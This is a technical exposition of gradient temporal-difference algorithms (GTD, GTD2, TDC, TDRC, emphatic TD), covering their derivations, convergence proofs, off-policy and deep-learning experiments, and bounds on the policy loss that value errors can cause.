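TD(0) changes the weights by αδφ. The average of δφ over all transitions is b − Aθ, which is zero at the TD fixed point, so its squared length can serve as an error to minimise:

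J(θ) = E[δφ]ᵀE[δφ] = (b − Aθ)ᵀ(b − Aθ)

J is the norm of the expected TD update, E[δφ]. In the two-state example, E[δφ] is 0.35θ, so J is smallest at the correct weight of zero. TD(0) diverges in this example because it adds a multiple of E[δφ] to the weight, which makes E[δφ] larger.

The derivative of b − Aθ with respect to the weights is −A. Leaving out a factor of 2, the direction of steepest descent is therefore

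−½∇J = Aᵀ(b − Aθ) = E[(φ − γφ′)φᵀ] E[δφ]

In the two-state example this is −0.35 × 0.35θ = −0.1225θ, which shrinks the weight. A now appears twice, so its negative sign cancels.

The gradient is a product of two averages. A program cannot estimate both from the same transition, because φ′ appears in each, which makes the two samples correlated. Gradient descent on the Bellman residual has a similar problem, but its averages are over the possible next states of a single state, so the program has to return to that state for a second sample. In this gradient, both averages are over all transitions, so any other independent transition could supply the second factor, and the program can estimate one of the averages from the transitions it has already seen.

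Sutton and colleagues considered storing either average. An estimate of A is easy to maintain because A does not depend on the weights, but it takes n² numbers for n features. They chose to store an estimate u of the vector E[δφ], which takes only n. The resulting algorithm is GTD:

u ← u + β(δφ − u)

θ ← θ + α(φ − γφ′)(φ·u)

The first line is a running average with its own step size β. It has to keep adjusting because E[δφ] changes with θ. The second line first computes the number φ·u and then multiplies a vector by it, so it never forms a matrix.

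GTD converged on Baird's star problem but learned less efficiently than TD(0) on a random walk. Sutton and colleagues conceded in the 2008 paper that GTD might not be a fully satisfactory solution in that form. In his doctoral thesis, *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning Algorithms* (2011), Maei traced the slowness to the matrix AᵀA, which has a worse condition number than A and governs GTD once u is accurate.

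The effect appears in a tabular problem with two states, where every episode ends after one step and 99 per cent of episodes start in the first state. A is diagonal, with entries 0.99 and 0.01. TD(0) shrinks the errors in the two values at rates of 0.99α and 0.01α. GTD squares the entries of A, so its rates are about 0.98α and 0.0001α, and it learns the second state's value a hundred times more slowly than TD(0).

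### The projected Bellman error as an objective

In 2009, Sutton and colleagues replaced the norm of the expected update with the mean squared projected Bellman error as the objective. Earlier methods had aimed for the point where this error is zero, but Sutton and colleagues believed they were the first to focus on minimising it. They also pointed to a passage by Antos, Szepesvári and Munos that had anticipated the idea.

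The error compares V with ΠTV, where Π is the least-squares projection onto the functions that the features can represent. Since V is already one of these functions, Π leaves it unchanged, and

ΠTV − V = Π(TV − V)

The projected error is thus the part of the Bellman residual that the features can represent. Finding it is a regression problem. The TD error δ is a noisy sample of the residual, so the program can look for the weights w that minimise E[(δ − φ·w)²]. Setting the derivative to zero gives Cw = E[δφ], where C = E[φφᵀ], and so

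w = C⁻¹E[δφ]

The projected residual in a state with features φ is φ·w. Its mean square is

E[(φ·w)²] = wᵀCw = E[δφ]ᵀC⁻¹E[δφ]

This differs from the norm of the expected TD update only by the factor C⁻¹. In the two-state example, C is 2.5, so w is 0.14θ and the projected residuals are 0.14θ and 0.28θ. One round of fitted value iteration adds these amounts to the two values. The mean square of the projected residuals is 0.049θ².

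The factor C⁻¹ makes the projected error independent of the features' units. Doubling both features and halving the weight leaves the value function and the projected error unchanged, but it doubles the norm of the expected update and quadruples its square. In the table with the rare state, C equals A, so AᵀC⁻¹A again has entries 0.99 and 0.01. Descent on the projected error therefore learns both values as fast as TD(0) does, once w is accurate.

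### GTD2 and TDC

The direction of steepest descent follows in the same way as before, with C⁻¹ in the middle:

−½∇(E[δφ]ᵀC⁻¹E[δφ]) = AᵀC⁻¹E[δφ]

Replacing C⁻¹E[δφ] by w and writing out Aᵀ gives

AᵀC⁻¹E[δφ] = E[(φ − γφ′)φᵀ]w = E[(φ − γφ′)(φ·w)]

This is a single average, which the program can sample one transition at a time. The result is GTD2:

θ ← θ + α(φ − γφ′)(φ·w)

TDC, which stands for TD with gradient correction, starts from the same gradient but splits Aᵀ into two parts, C − γE[φ′φᵀ]. The first part cancels C⁻¹:

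AᵀC⁻¹E[δφ] = (C − γE[φ′φᵀ])C⁻¹E[δφ] = E[δφ] − γE[φ′φᵀ]w

Sampling this expression gives

θ ← θ + αδφ − αγφ′(φ·w)

Both algorithms learn w by the standard incremental rule for linear regression:

w ← w + β(δ − φ·w)φ

On average, this rule changes w by β(E[δφ] − Cw). For fixed θ, w settles at C⁻¹E[δφ], so the program gets the effect of C⁻¹ without storing or inverting C. For the Go evaluation function with 63,303 parameters, θ and w together take about one megabyte, while LSTD's matrix takes 32 gigabytes.

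Written side by side, the updates differ only in where they use the observed TD error δ and where they use its prediction φ·w:

| Algorithm | Change in θ, divided by α |
|---|---|
| TD(0) | δφ |
| Residual gradient with one next state | δφ − δγφ′ |
| GTD2 | (φ·w)φ − (φ·w)γφ′ |
| TDC | δφ − (φ·w)γφ′ |

If w starts at zero, GTD2 cannot change θ until w becomes nonzero, whereas TDC initially makes the same updates as TD(0). As θ converges to the fixed point, w returns to zero and the correction in TDC disappears.

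In the two-state example, GTD2 changes the weight by an average of −0.35 × 0.14αθ = −0.049αθ once w has settled. For TDC, the TD(0) part adds 0.35αθ and the correction subtracts 2.85 × 0.14αθ = 0.399αθ, leaving the same −0.049αθ. Both methods therefore shrink the weight at a rate of 0.049α, whereas TD(0) made it grow at 0.35α. The residual gradient method shrinks it about eight times as fast, at 0.41α, with the same step size.

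### How the second weight vector replaces the second sample

In the game of winning and losing states, the residual gradient with one next state moves the values away from the correct ones because it uses the TD error of each transition to adjust the value of the state reached in that transition.

GTD2 and TDC use φ·w instead. At the start, w is an estimate of the average TD error over earlier visits. This average is zero at the correct values, so on average neither algorithm changes the values of the winning and losing states. The estimate is noisy, but its noise comes from earlier transitions and is independent of whether this game was a win. Double sampling removes the bias for the same reason.

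With a table, w holds each state's average TD error, which is its Bellman residual. When features are shared, w gives the same prediction for states with the same features, which is why B and C keep their correct values in the A, B, C example with two A states. Using w therefore removes the need for a second sample and changes the objective from the Bellman error to the projected error.

Maei derived TDC from the residual gradient by replacing the expected TD error given the state with the expected TD error given the features, and then approximating that expectation by a linear function of the features.

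### Off-policy data

A program can follow one policy, the behaviour policy, while evaluating another, the target policy. If the target policy always chooses the same action in a given state, the program can keep the transitions in which it took that action and discard the rest. In the version of the two-state example with actions left and right, a program that chooses at random and evaluates "always right" keeps about half its data.

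The transitions kept for training lead to the next states that the target policy would reach, but their starting states occur in the proportions that the behaviour policy produces. This mismatch can make TD(0) diverge, whereas GTD, GTD2 and TDC converge for any distribution of starting states that satisfies the conditions of their proofs.

For a target policy that chooses at random, the program can weight each update by ρ, the probability of the action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Maei's weighted form of TDC is

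θ ← θ + αρ[δφ − γφ′(φ·w)]

w ← w + β(ρδ − φ·w)φ

This approach uses one ratio per transition, whereas the method Precup, Sutton and Dasgupta proposed in 2001 multiplied the ratios over the whole history. In the left-right example, each ratio is 2 after a step right and 0 after a step left, so after twenty steps the product is about a million in one run out of a million and zero in the rest. With a single ratio, the weight never exceeds 2.

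Using one ratio lowers the variance, but it corrects only for the choice of action, not for how often the program visits each state. The algorithms therefore converge to the TD fixed point under the behaviour policy's state distribution. Kolter showed that this point can be far from the true values.

### Why GTD2 converges

GTD2 changes two weight vectors at once, and each change depends on the other vector. Sutton and colleagues analysed them as one system with 2n numbers. Let η be the ratio β/α, which stays constant, and let θ* be the TD fixed point. With x = w/√η and y = θ − θ*, the average changes in one update, divided by α√η, are

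change in x: −√ηCx − Ay

change in y: Aᵀx

The proof shows that every eigenvalue of this system has a negative real part. Take an eigenvector with parts x and y, scaled to length 1, and multiply the system by its complex conjugate. The two terms that contain A then form the difference between a number and its conjugate, which has no real part. What remains is

Re(λ) = −√η x*Cx

where x* is the conjugate transpose of x. C is positive definite, so the real part is negative unless x is zero. If x were zero, the eigenvalue itself would be zero, but this is impossible because the determinant of the system is (det A)², and A is non-singular by assumption.

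The terms with A transfer error between x and y without changing the total x·x + y·y, just as a swinging pendulum exchanges height for speed. The term with C reduces x, as friction slows the pendulum, and eventually brings both x and y to zero. This argument holds whatever the sign of A, so off-policy data cannot cause divergence. An existing theorem on stochastic approximation extends the result from the average changes to the noisy updates, so the weights converge to the fixed point with probability one.

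In the two-state example, the eigenvalues at η = 1 are −0.05 and −2.45, so the slower part of the error shrinks at a rate of 0.05α, close to the 0.049α for a settled w. If β is a hundredth of α, the eigenvalues are complex. The weight swings past zero and back, but the swings shrink at a rate of 0.0125α.

The proof for GTD is the same, with the identity matrix in place of C. GTD2 is also a method for finding a saddle point, as Yu (2017), in *On Convergence of some Gradient-based Temporal-Differences Algorithms for Off-Policy Learning*, explains, crediting Liu and colleagues. The function is

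w·(b − Aθ) − ½wᵀCw

GTD2 takes uphill steps in w and downhill steps in θ on the same function. For a given θ, the maximum of this function over w is half the mean squared projected Bellman error.

### Why TDC needs a fast second vector

The 2009 proof for TDC lets the ratio α/β shrink to zero, so that w eventually changes much faster than θ. While w adjusts, θ is almost constant. The average change in w is then β(E[δφ] − Cw), and because C is positive definite, w converges to C⁻¹E[δφ]. Over the longer time that θ takes to change, w has already settled. Substituting its settled value into TDC gives the average change

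αAᵀC⁻¹(b − Aθ)

The error θ − θ* therefore evolves according to the matrix −AᵀC⁻¹A. For any nonzero vector v, vᵀAᵀC⁻¹Av equals (Av)ᵀC⁻¹(Av), which is positive because C⁻¹ is positive definite and Av is not zero, so the error shrinks in every direction.

Maei later proved that TDC converges with a constant step-size ratio η = β/α if η is positive and greater than −λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of C⁻¹(A + Aᵀ)/2. If the program follows the policy it evaluates, λ is positive and any positive η is enough. With off-policy data λ may be negative, and then β, the step size for w, must be greater than −λα.

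In the two-state example, λ is −0.35/2.5 = −0.14, so η must exceed 0.14. Below this limit, w adapts too slowly for the correction to outweigh the TD(0) part, and the weight grows. GTD2 has no such limit because it doesn't change the weight when w is zero.

This limit creates a trade-off between speed and stability. If the program stays in state 2, TD(0) shrinks the weight at a rate of 0.2α, while GTD2, or TDC with a settled w, shrinks it at only 0.01α. A small β lets TDC avoid most of this delay. With β a hundredth of α and w starting at zero, TDC removes about five sixths of the error at roughly the speed of TD(0), before the correction builds up. But the same setting would make TDC diverge if both states were updated equally often.

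### What the proofs assume

Both 2009 proofs assume that A and C are non-singular. C is non-singular if the features are linearly independent over the states in the data, but A can still be singular or close to it. A near-singular A makes the LSTD solution erratic and the gradient algorithms very slow. In the two-state example with γ = 0.83, A is 0.01 and A²/C is 0.00004, so even with a step size of 1, reducing the error by a factor of 2.7 would take about 25,000 updates. *R-GTD* (2026) analyzes the singular cases.

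The step sizes must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, as for TD(0). GTD2 allows any constant positive ratio between β and α, provided neither step size exceeds 1. TDC requires α/β either to approach zero or to satisfy Maei's condition. The features and rewards must also have bounded second moments.

The assumption of independent transitions fits practice least well, because a program that acts in the world observes a sequence in which each transition starts where the last one ended. Sutton and colleagues stated in the 2008 paper that the proof for GTD also covers transitions selected from such a sequence, if the first state comes from the long-run distribution. However, the proof requires the average of the next update, given everything observed so far, to equal the overall average. In a sequence it generally does not, because the current state affects what comes next.

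Yu therefore treats these papers as proving convergence only for independent transitions, an assumption Yu calls unrealistic for reinforcement learning. The only earlier proof Yu found for real off-policy sequences was by Karmakar and Bhatnagar, who covered TDC and assumed that the weights stay bounded. Yu proved convergence for GTD2 and TDC on such sequences, mainly for versions that confine the weights to a bounded set. *Tight Finite Time Bounds of Two-Time-Scale Linear Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (2024) shows that, with suitable step sizes, the mean squared error in the weights of GTD, GTD2 and TDC falls in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of updates.

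The names of the algorithms vary between papers. The 2008 paper calls its algorithm GTD(0), but in later work GTD(0) usually means TDC, as *An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms on the Collision Task* (2021) points out. This is because Maei gave the name GTD(λ) to the version of TDC with eligibility traces. Yu uses the name GTDa for GTD2 and GTDb for TDC.

### The experiments of 2009

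Sutton and colleagues compared GTD, GTD2, TDC and TD(0) on four small problems without discounting. Three were versions of a random walk over five states in a row. Each episode started in the middle and moved left or right with equal probability until it left the row, with a reward of 1 for leaving on the right. The versions differed only in their features:

- The first used a table.
- The second gave each state a value of 0 for its own feature and ½ for the other four, so that an update to one state changed every other state's value three quarters as much as its own.
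- The third had only three features, too few to represent the correct values.

The fourth problem was a chain of 14 states with four features, which Boyan had used to test LSTD.

They tried step sizes α in powers of 2 and ratios β/α of ¼, ½, 1 and 2, with an additional lower value for the Boyan chain. Each setting ran for 100 to 500 episodes, and they averaged the results over 100 runs. GTD was the slowest on these problems. GTD2 was clearly faster, and TDC and TD(0) were faster still and close to each other. The ranking was the same for the projected error, the Bellman error, the norm of the expected update and the true value error. TDC sometimes did slightly better than TD(0), but it had a second step size to tune.

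The larger test was to learn an evaluation function for Go on a 9×9 board that would predict the winner when both sides chose legal moves at random. The function had 969,894 binary features, one for each possible pattern of stones in every region of 1×1, 2×2 or 3×3 points. Patterns that were equivalent by symmetry or position shared weights, which left 63,303 parameters. In each of 40 runs, the program learned from 1,000 games. The experimenters then froze the weights and estimated the remaining error on another 1,000 games.

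Sutton and colleagues measured this error by the norm of the expected TD update, because it was easiest to estimate at this size. GTD minimises this quantity, yet it again did worst. GTD2, TDC and TD(0) followed in that order, but they considered the differences between these three probably not significant. The standard errors were about 0.05, and they had tried only a coarse range of step sizes.

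In all these tests the program followed the policy it was evaluating, so TD(0) was guaranteed to converge to the fixed point with suitable step sizes. The only off-policy test was a version of Baird's star problem with seven states, eight weights and γ = 0.99. States 1 to 6 started with a value of 3 and state 7 with a value of 12. Over 50 sweeps, the projected error diverged under TD(0) and fell towards zero under the three gradient algorithms.

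With eight weights for seven states, C is singular, so the 2009 theorems do not strictly cover this problem. The argument still works because the updates change the weights only within a seven-dimensional space in which A and C can be inverted. Yu's later analysis does not require independent features.

From these results, Sutton and colleagues concluded that TDC appeared to extend linear TD to off-policy learning "with no penalty in performance". The experiments hardly tested this. All the speed comparisons were on-policy. The star problem was off-policy, but TD(0) diverges on it, so the two methods' speeds could not be compared there. The star experiment also had no sampling noise, because it updated every state in each sweep and each state had only one successor under the target policy.

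The ratio β/α also differed, at 10 on the star problem and no more than 2 on the random walks. Maei's condition requires a ratio above about 0.8 on the star problem, so the two smallest ratios tried on the random walks would not satisfy it there. TDC's on-policy speed therefore does not show how fast it is with a ratio that is safe off-policy.

In his thesis, Maei corrected some mislabelled graphs from the 2009 paper. He kept its general conclusions but described TDC as a bit slower than TD(0) on on-policy problems.

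## How fast gradient temporal-difference learning is, and how far it extends

The 2009 experiments compared learning speeds only on data from the policy under evaluation, with step sizes tuned for each problem. Later work found that gradient TD can be much slower than TD(0), and that settings that speed it up can also make it unstable. Researchers have since tried to match TD(0)'s speed without losing convergence, and to extend the method to neural networks.

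### Where the slowness comes from

Once w has settled, the error in θ shrinks at a rate set by the matrix AᵀC⁻¹A under GTD2 and TDC, and by A under TD(0). In a direction where A is small compared with C, GTD2 and TDC therefore learn at a rate proportional to the square of that small ratio.

A feature that equals 1 in every state is enough to cause this. Suppose the program follows the policy it evaluates, γ is 0.95, and there are two features. One is +1 or −1 at random, independently at every step, and the other is always 1. C is then the identity matrix. The random feature says nothing about its next value, so its entry in A is 1. The constant feature has the entry 1 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.05, and the entries off the diagonal are zero. With a step size α of 0.1, the average updates reduce the errors in the two weights as follows:

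| Feature | Rate under TD(0) | Updates to reach 1 per cent of the error | Rate under GTD2 or TDC | Updates to reach 1 per cent of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sign | α | 44 | α | 44 |
| Constant | 0.05α | 920 | 0.0025α | 18,400 |

For a constant feature, the gradient methods are slower than TD(0) by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 20 here and 100 at γ = 0.99. Features that change slowly from one state to the next have almost the same problem. A larger step size cannot make up the difference, because the weight of the random feature diverges if α exceeds 2.

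### A second step size that can switch off the correction

A very small step size β for w lets TDC avoid this slowness, because TDC then behaves almost like TD(0).

In *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020), Ghiassian, Patterson and colleagues tested how much this matters by varying the ratio β/α from 1/64 to 64. They used Boyan's chain, Baird's star problem and the five-state random walk from 2009. In their random walk, the program moved left or right with equal probability but evaluated a policy that goes right 60 per cent of the time. They summed the square root of the projected error over 3,000 steps and averaged the sums over 200 runs.

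TDC almost always did best at the smallest ratio, where it was practically TD(0), but in the star problem it needed a ratio of at least 1. Earlier studies had found TDC about as fast as TD(0). Ghiassian and colleagues attribute this to the experimenters choosing a β so small that the correction almost disappeared. To choose β for a new problem, someone would have to know whether TD(0) is stable on it, and if it is, TDC is unnecessary.

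### The saddle-point view

On average, an ordinary stochastic gradient step follows the gradient of the objective at the current weights. GTD2's average step in θ is αAᵀw, which matches the gradient of the projected error only when w has settled. While w is zero, for example, GTD2 does not change θ. Csaba Szepesvári pointed out in 2010 that GTD and GTD2 are therefore not true stochastic gradient methods for the objectives that motivated them. The standard theory of such methods, which gives rates of convergence, did not apply to them.

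Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) solved this by changing the objective in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Proximal Gradient TD Algorithms*, first published in 2015. GTD2 takes true stochastic gradient steps, uphill in w and downhill in θ, on the saddle-point function that Yu credits to them. GTD does the same, with the identity matrix in place of C. They then used saddle-point theory to derive the first bounds for a finite number n of transitions.

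The bounds assume independent transitions and apply to revised versions of the algorithms, which confine both vectors to bounded sets, use a constant step size proportional to 1/√n (where n is the number of transitions), and return the average of the weights over the run. With high probability, the saddle-point error then falls in proportion to 1/√n. This error bounds the squared size of b − Aθ, so the part of the value-error bound that comes from limited data falls only in proportion to 1/∜n, and halving it takes 16 times as many transitions.

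For off-policy data the value error is at most

[(1 + γ√ρmax)/(1 − γ)] × (error of the best fit) + constant × √(saddle-point error/σ)

where ρmax is the largest probability ratio between the two policies and σ is the smallest singular value of AᵀC⁻¹A for GTD2. The bound holds only if the data meet Kolter's condition, which keeps the two policies from differing too much. The small direction of A reappears in σ. With the random and constant features σ is 0.0025, which makes the second term 20 times as large as it would be at σ = 1.

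Liu and colleagues concluded that gradient TD is comparable to least-squares methods. Its bound does shrink at the same rate as the off-policy bound that Antos and colleagues had proved, in proportion to 1/n^(1/4). But the on-policy bounds for LSTD that Liu and colleagues review shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many transitions are enough to halve the bound. The more recent result for GTD, GTD2 and TDC also amounts to a square-root rate, because the mean squared error in their weights falls as 1/k after k updates.

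The saddle-point form also allowed faster solvers. GTD2-MP takes a trial step, recomputes the update at the trial point, and applies that update to the original weights. This improves the noise-free part of the bound from 1/√n to 1/n, but noise still adds a term of order 1/√n. On an energy-storage task, Liu and colleagues measured a final projected error of 138.6 for GTD2-MP and 176.4 for GTD2. Ghiassian and colleagues doubted that GTD2-MP is better in general, citing two later comparisons that found no improvement.

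TDC has no known saddle-point form because, in one of the two places where GTD2 uses w, TDC uses the value that w converges to. According to *Proximal Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020), later finite-sample analyses covered TDC by treating the two vectors as changing on different time scales.

### Tests against plain off-policy TD

When Ghiassian and colleagues did not tune the ratio β/α, GTD2 was generally slower than the other methods. TDC was usually much faster than GTD2 but fell behind on Boyan's chain, apparently because of noise in w. TD(0) did very well on the chain and on every version of the random walk, including the off-policy ones, and diverged only on the star problem. Vtrace, a variant of TD that caps the probability ratios at 1, diverged there too. Capping the ratios reduces their variance but does not change how often the program updates each state, and those update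 frequencies make TD(0) diverge.

*An Empirical Comparison of Off-policy Prediction Learning Algorithms on the Collision Task* examined a single problem in much more detail. A vehicle moves along eight states towards an obstacle. Each episode starts in one of the first four states, where the only action is to move forward. In the last four, the vehicle moves forward or turns away with equal probability. Turning away ends the episode without reward, and moving forward from the last state causes a collision and earns a reward of 1. The task is to predict the value of always moving forward, with γ = 0.9, so the true values rise from 0.48 in the first state to 1 in the last.

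Each state had six binary features, three of them set to 1 at random, so the program could not represent the values exactly. The experimenters ran eleven algorithms with about 20,000 combinations of settings in total. For each combination they averaged the value error over 20,000 steps and 50 runs. Estimates of zero have an error of about 0.7 on their scale, and the best possible weights have about 0.05. With the best settings, the algorithms fell into these groups:

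| Algorithms | Error at λ = 0 | Lowest error at any λ |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of emphatic TD | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Plain off-policy TD and five gradient methods | about 0.32, lower for the accelerated GTD2 | 0.10 |
| Vtrace, Tree Backup and ABTD | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Plain off-policy TD thus performed as well as the gradient methods and had one fewer step size to tune. Like the other algorithms, it diverged only when the step size was too large. Among the gradient methods, TDC's error was similar to or lower than GTD2's at every setting. Accelerated GTD2 reached the lowest error at λ = 0, but at some settings its error fell and then rose.

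The algorithms in the last group bootstrap more when probability ratios become large, to limit the variance that comes from multiplying them. Each step forward in the last four states has a ratio of 2, so the product over an episode never exceeds 2⁴ = 16. At this level of variance, the extra bootstrapping seems to have reduced accuracy more than the lower variance improved it. Longer episodes could reverse this result, since the largest product doubles with each additional choice. The paper stresses that a ranking from one task may not hold on others, and suggests testing on tasks with more variable ratios next.

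### Regularising the second vector

TDRC, the algorithm that Ghiassian and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes the compromise between TD(0) and TDC explicit. It updates θ as TDC does, uses the same step size for both vectors, and adds a term that pulls w towards zero:

w ← w + α(δ − φ·w)φ − αμw

The constant μ is 1 by default. Statisticians call this ridge regression and use it to reduce variance, though it adds some bias. The bias eventually disappears because w is zero at the TD fixed point even without regularisation, so regularising changes the path of the weights but not the solution.

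With a single feature and a settled w, TDRC shrinks the error in θ at a rate of

αA(A + μ)/(C + μ)

This rate equals TDC's rate of αA²/C at μ = 0 and approaches TD(0)'s rate of αA as μ grows. For the constant feature, with A = 0.05, C = 1 and μ = 1, it is 0.026α, about half TD(0)'s rate and ten times TDC's.

By the same formula, when A is negative, the rate is positive only if μ is smaller than −A. In the two-state example A is −0.35, so the default μ of 1 is too large, and the weight grows at about 0.07α, a fifth of the rate under TD(0). The theorem that Ghiassian and colleagues proved includes this bound. If A is not positive definite, the ratio of the step sizes must satisfy the same condition as for TDC, and μ must stay below a bound that depends on A. The bound also depends on the scale of the features. Doubling both features in the two-state example quadruples A and raises the bound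 to 1.4, so the default becomes safe.

TDRC with μ fixed at 1 did well on every problem in the prediction experiments, including the star problem, while each of the other methods did noticeably worse on at least one. Values of μ from 0.1 to 6.4 gave similar results. These results support the default for similar problems, but the two-state example shows that it is not safe everywhere.

Regularisation mattered even more when the policy changed during learning. On a car-on-a-hill task with linear features, the TDC version of Q-learning failed to find a reasonable policy because the corrections grew rapidly. The TDRC version matched ordinary Q-learning.

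### Reweighting the updates

Emphatic TD, which Sutton and colleagues introduced in 2015, needs neither a second vector nor a second step size. It keeps the direction of the off-policy TD(0) update and changes its size:

F ← 1 + γρ′F,  θ ← θ + αFρδφ

where ρ is the probability ratio for the current action and ρ′ the ratio for the previous one. F starts at 1. It grows while the program acts as the target policy would and returns to 1 after an action that the target policy never takes.

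On average, F gives each state a weight f(s) that counts the updates made there and, discounted, all the visits that would follow if the program switched to the target policy at some earlier state. These weights satisfy

f(s′) = d(s′) + γ Σ f(s)P(s′|s)

where d is the program's own distribution and P gives the transitions under the target policy. With the weights f, the balance of updates in each state, which was negative for state 2 under equal weighting, is exactly d(s′). This is positive, so A is positive definite.

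In the two-state example with equal data, f is 0.5 for state 1 and 19.5 for state 2. This gives state 2 97.5 per cent of the weight, well above the 82 per cent needed for stability, and A rises from −0.35 to 3.45. With a reward of 1 for leaving state 1, the fixed point also improves, from θ = −1.43 under ordinary TD to 0.14, and its error falls from 4.2 times that of the best fit to 1.01 times. Patterson, White and White (2021), in *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the emphatic weights also prevent the unlimited errors in Kolter's example.

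The drawback is high variance. In the version of the two-state example with actions left and right, ρ is 2 or 0 with equal probability. F averages 20, but it reaches about 1,300 after ten consecutive steps to the right. Its variance is infinite because each step multiplies the average of F² by about 1.8 and then adds more. Yu proved that the weights still converge with probability one, but a single update can move them far from the solution unless the step size is very small.

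The collision task does not test this weakness, because its episodes are short and F resets with each one. Ghiassian, Rafiee and Sutton (2017), in *A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning*, compared emphatic TD with TD(0) on the car-on-a-hill task. Emphatic TD reached a lower final error both on-policy and off-policy, but it was significantly slower off-policy. A later version replaces γ in the formula for F with a smaller number to reduce the variance, but this extra parameter brought no benefit on the collision task.

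### From linear features to curved functions

All these results assume linear features. With a neural network, the functions that the weights can represent form a curved surface, and finding the nearest point on it is a hard optimisation problem. In 2009, Maei and his colleagues replaced the surface with its tangent plane at the current weights, so the gradient ∇V(s) replaces the features φ(s).

These features change with θ, so the gradient of the projected error contains another term. For GTD2 the update becomes

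θ ← θ + α[(φ − γφ′)(φ·w) − (δ − φ·w)Hw]

where φ = ∇V(s), φ′ = ∇V(s′), and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of V(s) with respect to the weights. In the linear case H is zero, which leaves the original GTD2. The program does not have to store H, since it can compute the product Hw directly at a cost proportional to the number of weights. The method converges under suitable conditions, but the guarantee is local: the weights settle where the gradient of the projected error is zero, and a better solution may exist elsewhere. Patterson and colleagues note that few people adopted the method, and they mention the Hessian product as an obstacle.

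Their own objective avoids it. For any number x, the largest value of 2xg − g² over all g is x², reached at g = x. The mean squared Bellman error is therefore the maximum over all functions g of

Σ d(s)[2δ̄(s)g(s) − g(s)²]

where δ̄(s) is the average TD error in state s. The generalised projected Bellman error is the same maximum over a restricted class of functions g. If g is linear in the features of a linear value function, the result is the ordinary projected error. If g can be any function, it is the Bellman error. Antos and colleagues' objective for LSPI has the same form, with g as the difference between their auxiliary function and Q.

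In the example with states A1 and A2, the correct values of B and C are therefore also a minimum if g depends only on the observed features. A program can train g only on what it observes, so it can always estimate this objective from data, unlike the Bellman error.

Since g has its own weights, it does not change when θ does, and no second derivatives appear. A program trains g by regression to predict δ. The nonlinear form of TDC is then

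θ ← θ + α[δ∇V(s) − γg(s)∇V(s′)]

Patterson and colleagues tested a regularised version of gradient temporal-difference learning with neural networks on four control problems. They found it more stable from run to run and less sensitive to its settings than the alternatives.

Ghiassian and colleagues had already tested this kind of update in 2020 on two simplified Atari games, with g as an additional output of the Q-network. Over 30 runs without target networks, the TDC version earned clearly more reward than Q-learning. TDRC with μ = 1 scored between the two, and smaller values of μ did best. A strong correction helped in these games, whereas TDC had mostly done best with almost no correction in the small linear problems.

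### Gradient TD in deep reinforcement learning

One-step updates pass information about a reward back only one state at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the TD error in the generalised objective with the TD(λ) error, a sum of future TD errors in which each step counts γλ times as much as the one before. The paper derives versions of GTD2, TDC and TDRC for stored sequences of transitions, and equivalent versions with eligibility traces that update at every step. The proof of equivalence assumes that the weights stay fixed during an episode, so the equivalence is only approximate when the weights change at every step.

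Gradient PPO uses the versions for stored sequences in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another estimates state values. PPO computes its value targets once for each batch of experience and keeps them fixed while it trains on the batch. Gradient PPO must recompute them after every update because its gradient includes their dependence on the weights. With a parallel implementation, it still ran as fast as PPO.

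In four simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs each, Gradient PPO clearly outperformed PPO on Ant and HalfCheetah and did about as well on Walker and Hopper. Some of the advantage may come from tuning, because the experimenters searched for a good common setting of Gradient PPO's learning rates and λ on these same tasks but ran PPO with its usual defaults. In the more informative comparison, among the gradient methods, replacing TDRC with TDC or GTD2 made the results much worse.

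The versions with eligibility traces suit programs that cannot store past transitions, such as those on small mobile robots. Elelimy and colleagues tested QRC(λ), a form of Q-learning based on TDRC, on five simplified Atari games. Over 30 runs, it did better on every game than ordinary Q(λ) and StreamQ, a recent method that adds a special optimiser and initialisation to Q(λ). They tuned Q(λ) in the same way as QRC(λ), so tuning is less likely to explain the advantage over Q(λ), but they ran StreamQ with its published settings.

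Neither algorithm learned from strongly off-policy data. Gradient PPO trains on recent experience from its own policy, because Elelimy and colleagues expected probability ratios to add too much variance. QRC(λ) resets its traces whenever the program takes an action other than the one with the highest estimated value. The experiments therefore show that gradient corrections can improve learning in settings where semi-gradient methods already work. Nobody has yet proved that TDC or TDRC, the versions that performed best, converges with a nonlinear approximator.

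## Whether a stable value function gives a good policy

The results so far mostly concern weights and values, but a program that has to act needs a good policy, and it usually follows the greedy policy for its estimates. Weights can converge to inaccurate values, and neither convergence nor accuracy determines how well the greedy policy performs. Ernst and colleagues got better policies from Extra-Trees than from the provably convergent kd-trees, and Lagoudakis and Parr found that residual minimisation produced plausible values but poor policies. Even very inaccurate values can be harmless, since adding 1,000 to every Q-value leaves the greedy policy unchanged.

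### What a value error can cost

Accurate values do guarantee a reasonable policy if accuracy refers to the largest error at any state. Suppose an estimate is within ε of the optimal value function V* everywhere. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that the return of the greedy policy then falls short of the optimum by at most

2γε/(1−γ)

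from any starting state. This tightened an earlier bound by Dimitri Bertsekas by a factor of γ. The loss can be 38 times ε at γ = 0.95 and 198 times ε at γ = 0.99.

The proof starts from the state with the largest loss, L. The greedy action appears at least as good there as the optimal one. The estimates may make the greedy action look better than it is by up to γε, and the optimal action worse than it is by up to γε, so choosing the greedy action adds at most 2γε to the loss. The loss from the next state onward is at most L and is discounted by γ. Therefore L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the bound L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

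The loss can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose that in one state the program can either wait, with a reward of −1.89 per step, or move, with a reward of zero, to another state, where it stays and receives no further reward. Moving is optimal, so both states have a true value of zero. Let the estimates be 1 for the waiting state and −1 for the other, so that ε = 1. At γ = 0.95, the estimated value of waiting is −1.89 + 0.95 = −0.94, and that of moving is −0.95. The program therefore waits forever and loses 1.89/0.05 = 37.8.

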